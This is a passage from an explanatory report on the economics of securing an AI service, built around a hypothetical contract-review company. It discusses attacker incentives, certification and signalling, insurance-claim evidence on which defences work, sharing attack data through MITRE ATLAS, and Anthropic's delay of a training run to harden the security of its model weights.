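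Responding quickly to a break-in also matters. Coalition's average claim fell by 19% in 2025, to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Coalition credits stronger security and faster response, though it didn't separate their effects and has an interest in its customers looking well protected. The exercise in which only the finance director could revoke a key probably did more to shorten Company R's response time than any of its tables of techniques.

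### Being a harder target

Better defences divert an attacker only if the attacker is willing to accept another victim, can see which victims are easier to attack, and has too little time or money to attack them all.

| Attacker | Would they move on? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller looking for open model servers | yes | any server will do, and a scan shows which ones have no login |
| Thief who wants provider keys | usually | another company's keys are worth as much |
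| Publisher of a poisoned package | no | the package reaches everyone who installs it |
| Competitor who wants Company R's weights | no | nobody else has them |
| State that wants one particular contract | perhaps | the law firms on both sides have copies |

The last row shows that diverting an attack doesn't always benefit the company. If Company R is too hard to break into, the state may instead attack the law firm that pays it.

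Suppose a thief values a day's work at $500 and can sell stolen provider keys for $3,000. A one-day break-in is worth the effort, but a ten-day one isn't. A competitor who would pay $1 million for the weights would keep going for 100 days, because at the same daily rate the work would cost only $50,000. Making the theft harder won't send this competitor to another target, but it gives the company more time to notice the attack.

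Better security also diverts a thief to another target only if the thief can see the difference in advance. A thief can see a login page from the internet but can't see limits on outbound data until they are inside, so those limits reduce the loss but probably don't divert anyone.

Cheap AI agents may weaken this effect. If an agent can do ten days' work for $20, a thief has little reason to choose an easy victim over a hard one. If every company required a login, resellers would have no easy servers left and might put more effort into breaking into protected ones.

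The argument above is mostly reasoning, with little direct evidence. The closest finding in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* is that financial firms suffer many attacks even though they invest in the best defences, because more attackers target them.

### What customers can see

Law firms can't easily tell whether Company R is secure. Its website looks much like a careless competitor's, and a year without a reported breach could mean good defences, good luck or a breach that nobody noticed. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970, using the market for used cars.

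Suppose a law firm would pay $100,000 a year for a secure service and $60,000 for an insecure one. If half the sellers are secure and the firm can't tell which, it will pay at most $80,000. A secure service that costs $90,000 a year to run would lose money at that price. Once such sellers leave the market, only insecure ones remain. *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020), which is based on interviews with practitioners, found a similar breakdown in the market for security products, where even professional buyers struggled to judge what they were buying.

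Audits and certificates help only with what they cover. An ISO 27001 certificate, for example, shows that a company manages security systematically within a scope that the company defines. Company R could have obtained one for its main service while strangers were using its sixteenth server. Certificates also tend to record whether a company has a defence, but *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how well the company runs it matters more.

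Some certificates are worth having simply because customers demand them. British companies need one called Cyber Essentials to win certain government contracts. In a test on four imaginary companies, its measures at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the relevant flaws. The true figure is probably much lower, because the test assumed that the companies installed fixes on time and the researchers picked flaws at random, which real attackers don't do.

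A customer can learn more from contract terms, because a company loses money if its promise turns out to be false. Suppose Company R promises to pay a law firm $100,000 if an intruder reads the firm's contracts through the gateway. With the original 30% chance of a break-in, the promise would cost Company R an average of $30,000 a year. The two defences cut the expected loss from that path by 90%. If they do so by making a break-in less likely, the average cost falls to $3,000 a year, and a competitor without them would have to charge far more to offer the same terms. The promise is worth something only if Company R could afford to pay, so a customer should also ask about its insurance.

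The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have cybersecurity suited to their purpose, including protection against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A contract-review tool for law firms probably falls into neither group, although Company R's two outside providers may well be in the second. Where these duties apply, they narrow the gap between careful and careless companies, because all must meet the same minimum. A company that already has a good threat model benefits mainly from having less paperwork left to do.

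Investors, like customers, seem to notice security mostly when it fails. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) examined almost 3,000 American companies and found that share prices lagged by an average of up to 4.9% after a reported incident, with the largest gap after 250 trading days, or about a year. In finance the gap reached 8.5%. This is only a correlation, and other events during the year could also have affected share prices.

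### Evidence from breaches and insurance claims

The best evidence on which security practices work comes from comparing companies' defences with their breaches or insurance claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers 11 industry studies and seven university studies of real organisations. The most effective measure was reducing the number of ways in, by closing ports and hardening systems. In a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh, companies that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Companies that tightly controlled powerful accounts, the next best measure, were 2.92 times less likely to do so.

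Findings on the use of a second login step show how hard such results are to interpret. It reduced break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but it ranked last among the measures in Marsh's comparison of whole companies, with a ratio of 1.44. Companies may have applied it inconsistently, or Marsh's clients may have faced more capable attackers. In another study, companies with a second login step were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% compared with 81% of those without one). A second login step has no obvious effect on recovery, so the companies that used it were probably better run in other ways.

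That problem affects nearly all of the studies, because few were designed to test cause and effect. Many rely on companies' own answers to questionnaires, or measure only what a scan can detect from outside. Insurers and security vendors wrote most of them. According to the review, it is somewhat reassuring that the best measures are unglamorous work that is hard to sell.

A company's size may also explain more about its security incidents than its defences do. In one study of web hosting providers, the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the differences in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) cites a study that linked security investment to fewer breaches at less digitalised organisations but more breaches at highly digitalised ones. Perhaps the highly digitalised organisations spent more because attackers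 were already targeting them, or found breaches that others missed.

None of these studies measures the effect of threat modelling on its own. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) comes closest. In it, companies that regularly held tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Computer Weekly reports that Marsh compared thousands of companies' self-assessments with their insurance claims. If the exercises caused the whole difference, and the same 13% applied to Company R's remaining expected loss of $98,000, they would reduce that loss by about $12,700 a year. But companies that make time for drills probably do other things well too, which could explain some of the difference.

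A trial would have to be very large to show reliably whether threat modelling reduces insurance claims. Coalition's customers made claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025. If threat modelling cut that rate by 13%, researchers would need to follow about 55,000 companies in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders, so even a trial that included all of them might be too small.

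The estimates by Company R's engineers also look high next to Coalition's claims rate. They imply a 53% chance of at least one of the five losses in a year, which is 34 times Coalition's rate. Part of the gap arises because many incidents never lead to a claim and most policyholders probably don't run an AI gateway that is open to the internet, but the engineers may still have set their chances too high. If every risk were smaller by the same proportion, the outbound limits would still pay for themselves with risks as low as about 29% of the estimates, but the locked-down gateway would need risks of at least about 63%.

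Insurers could reward good security with lower premiums, but many don't know what to reward. A RAND researcher quoted in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers* says that many keep customers' applications and claims in separate systems, so they can't match defences to losses. The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, says the evidence suggests that insurers do influence their customers' security. Scholars are generally more sceptical, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The paper takes a middle position because the best quarter of American cyber insurers pay out, on average, a 29% smaller share of their premiums than the market does, which it argues accurate pricing alone can't explain. However, ranking insurers by their results will always produce a gap, some of which may be luck, and an insurer can also do well by choosing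 safer customers without making anyone safer.

### Sharing with competitors

Banks and security vendors contributed to MITRE's Secure AI project, and anyone can read the results in ATLAS. If knowledge of attacks gave companies a private advantage, they would keep it to themselves. The contributors Cunningham and Dotter thank include the banks Citigroup and JPMorganChase, which compete for many of the same customers, and the vendors CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which both sell products that detect attacks.

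Sharing makes sense because the valuable part of a threat model is specific to its owner. A bank loses little by describing a new technique, since its competitors can't use the description to win its customers, and it gains if another bank's warning reaches it before the attackers do. Company R should keep its map private, however, because the map would be very useful to a thief, even though a competitor would have no use for it.

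Incidents are harder to share than techniques because they can embarrass the victim. The project's AI Incident Sharing Initiative therefore lets contributors exchange anonymised data about real attacks, and CrowdStrike says it contributed such data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense is still asking more companies to do the same on its *Secure AI* page. Each company has an incentive to wait for others to contribute, because the finished catalogue is free to everyone. Contributors may get data earlier and some influence over what the catalogue covers, and vendors also get publicity. Company R could report the probes on its test server in an hour without revealing anything about its customers.

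### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 staff away from the teams that build its models, and that it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision.

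Anthropic had been strengthening its security for months. According to Fortune (2026), it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Blocking outbound traffic is the same kind of defence that came out best for Company R, but Anthropic applied it on a far larger scale.

The six-week delay set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year. Suppose Anthropic had a 12-month lead and the theft of its weights could erase it. Counting only this model and this lead, the delay would protect as much of the lead, on average, as it used up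 if it reduced the chance of theft by about 12 percentage points (6 ÷ 52). With a six-month lead, the reduction would have to be about 23 points. Those are large reductions, so the commercial case for the delay looks weak unless the improvements also protect later models. Amodei presents the decision as a matter of safety, and stolen weights could do harm unrelated to Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors value security, because the same essay covered alignment, staffing and proposals for new laws, and the company had been listed for less than a month.

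Amodei believes that responsible practices bring a commercial benefit, mainly in hiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that people join Anthropic because of such practices and say so to the companies they turned down, which pushes those companies to copy the practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as he hopes, any advantage from better security will be temporary, because competitors will adopt it too. A laboratory that had met the higher security standard by November would still have had one less reason to wait.
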